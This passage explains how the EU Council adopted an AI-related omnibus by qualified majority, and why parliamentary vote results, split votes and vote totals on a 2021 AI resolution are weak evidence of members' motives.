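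The Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 June at a meeting of employment, social policy, health and consumer ministers in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). These ministers could adopt the law whatever its subject, because any formation of the Council can adopt a text that governments have already agreed on, and their ambassadors had approved this one on 24 June.

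The Council needed a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining makes this majority harder to reach, so it has the same effect as voting against. The Omnibus could have failed if more than a quarter of the votes in the Council had been abstentions from large countries. In the Parliament, by contrast, the 174 abstentions did not count towards the result.

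### Why votes are poor evidence of motives

A vote on a whole text combines opinions about all its parts, so the result can be misleading about any one of them. Suppose three equally large groups vote on a resolution with paragraphs on stop buttons, audits and face recognition. The first group opposes only the paragraph on audits, the second opposes only the one on face recognition, and the third supports all three. In separate votes, the paragraph on stop buttons would pass unanimously and the other two would each pass by two groups to one. But if the first two groups reject the whole resolution because of the one paragraph they each oppose, it fails by two groups to one. Someone looking only at that result might conclude that most members opposed stop buttons.

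Split votes reduce this problem, but members request them where they expect a disagreement or want to expose one. The seven paragraphs they picked out in January 2021 therefore probably make the resolution look more controversial than it was. In *Off the Record* (2006), Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues found that the Parliament's recorded votes were also unrepresentative of all its votes, partly because groups could choose which ones to have recorded. Final votes are now always recorded by roll call, which removes this bias from their totals but not from the votes on amendments and single paragraphs.

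Vote totals for a single paragraph are also easy to misread. In January 2021, 253 members voted against independent audits. In the final vote, the Socialists, the Greens and The Left together had 252 voting members, and the EPP and the ECR had 243. Both figures are close to 253, so the total alone does not show whether the opposition came mainly from the left or the right.

Members' explanations of their votes are most useful when they cite specific wording, as the Socialists did on weapons and face recognition. But a group still has reasons to present its vote in the best light. The Socialists could defend their opposition to killer robots to almost any voter, while "we don't support reports by that group" would have persuaded fewer people. They gave both reasons, which makes their statement more credible but doesn't show how much each mattered to the 132 members who voted no, or why ten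 others voted yes.
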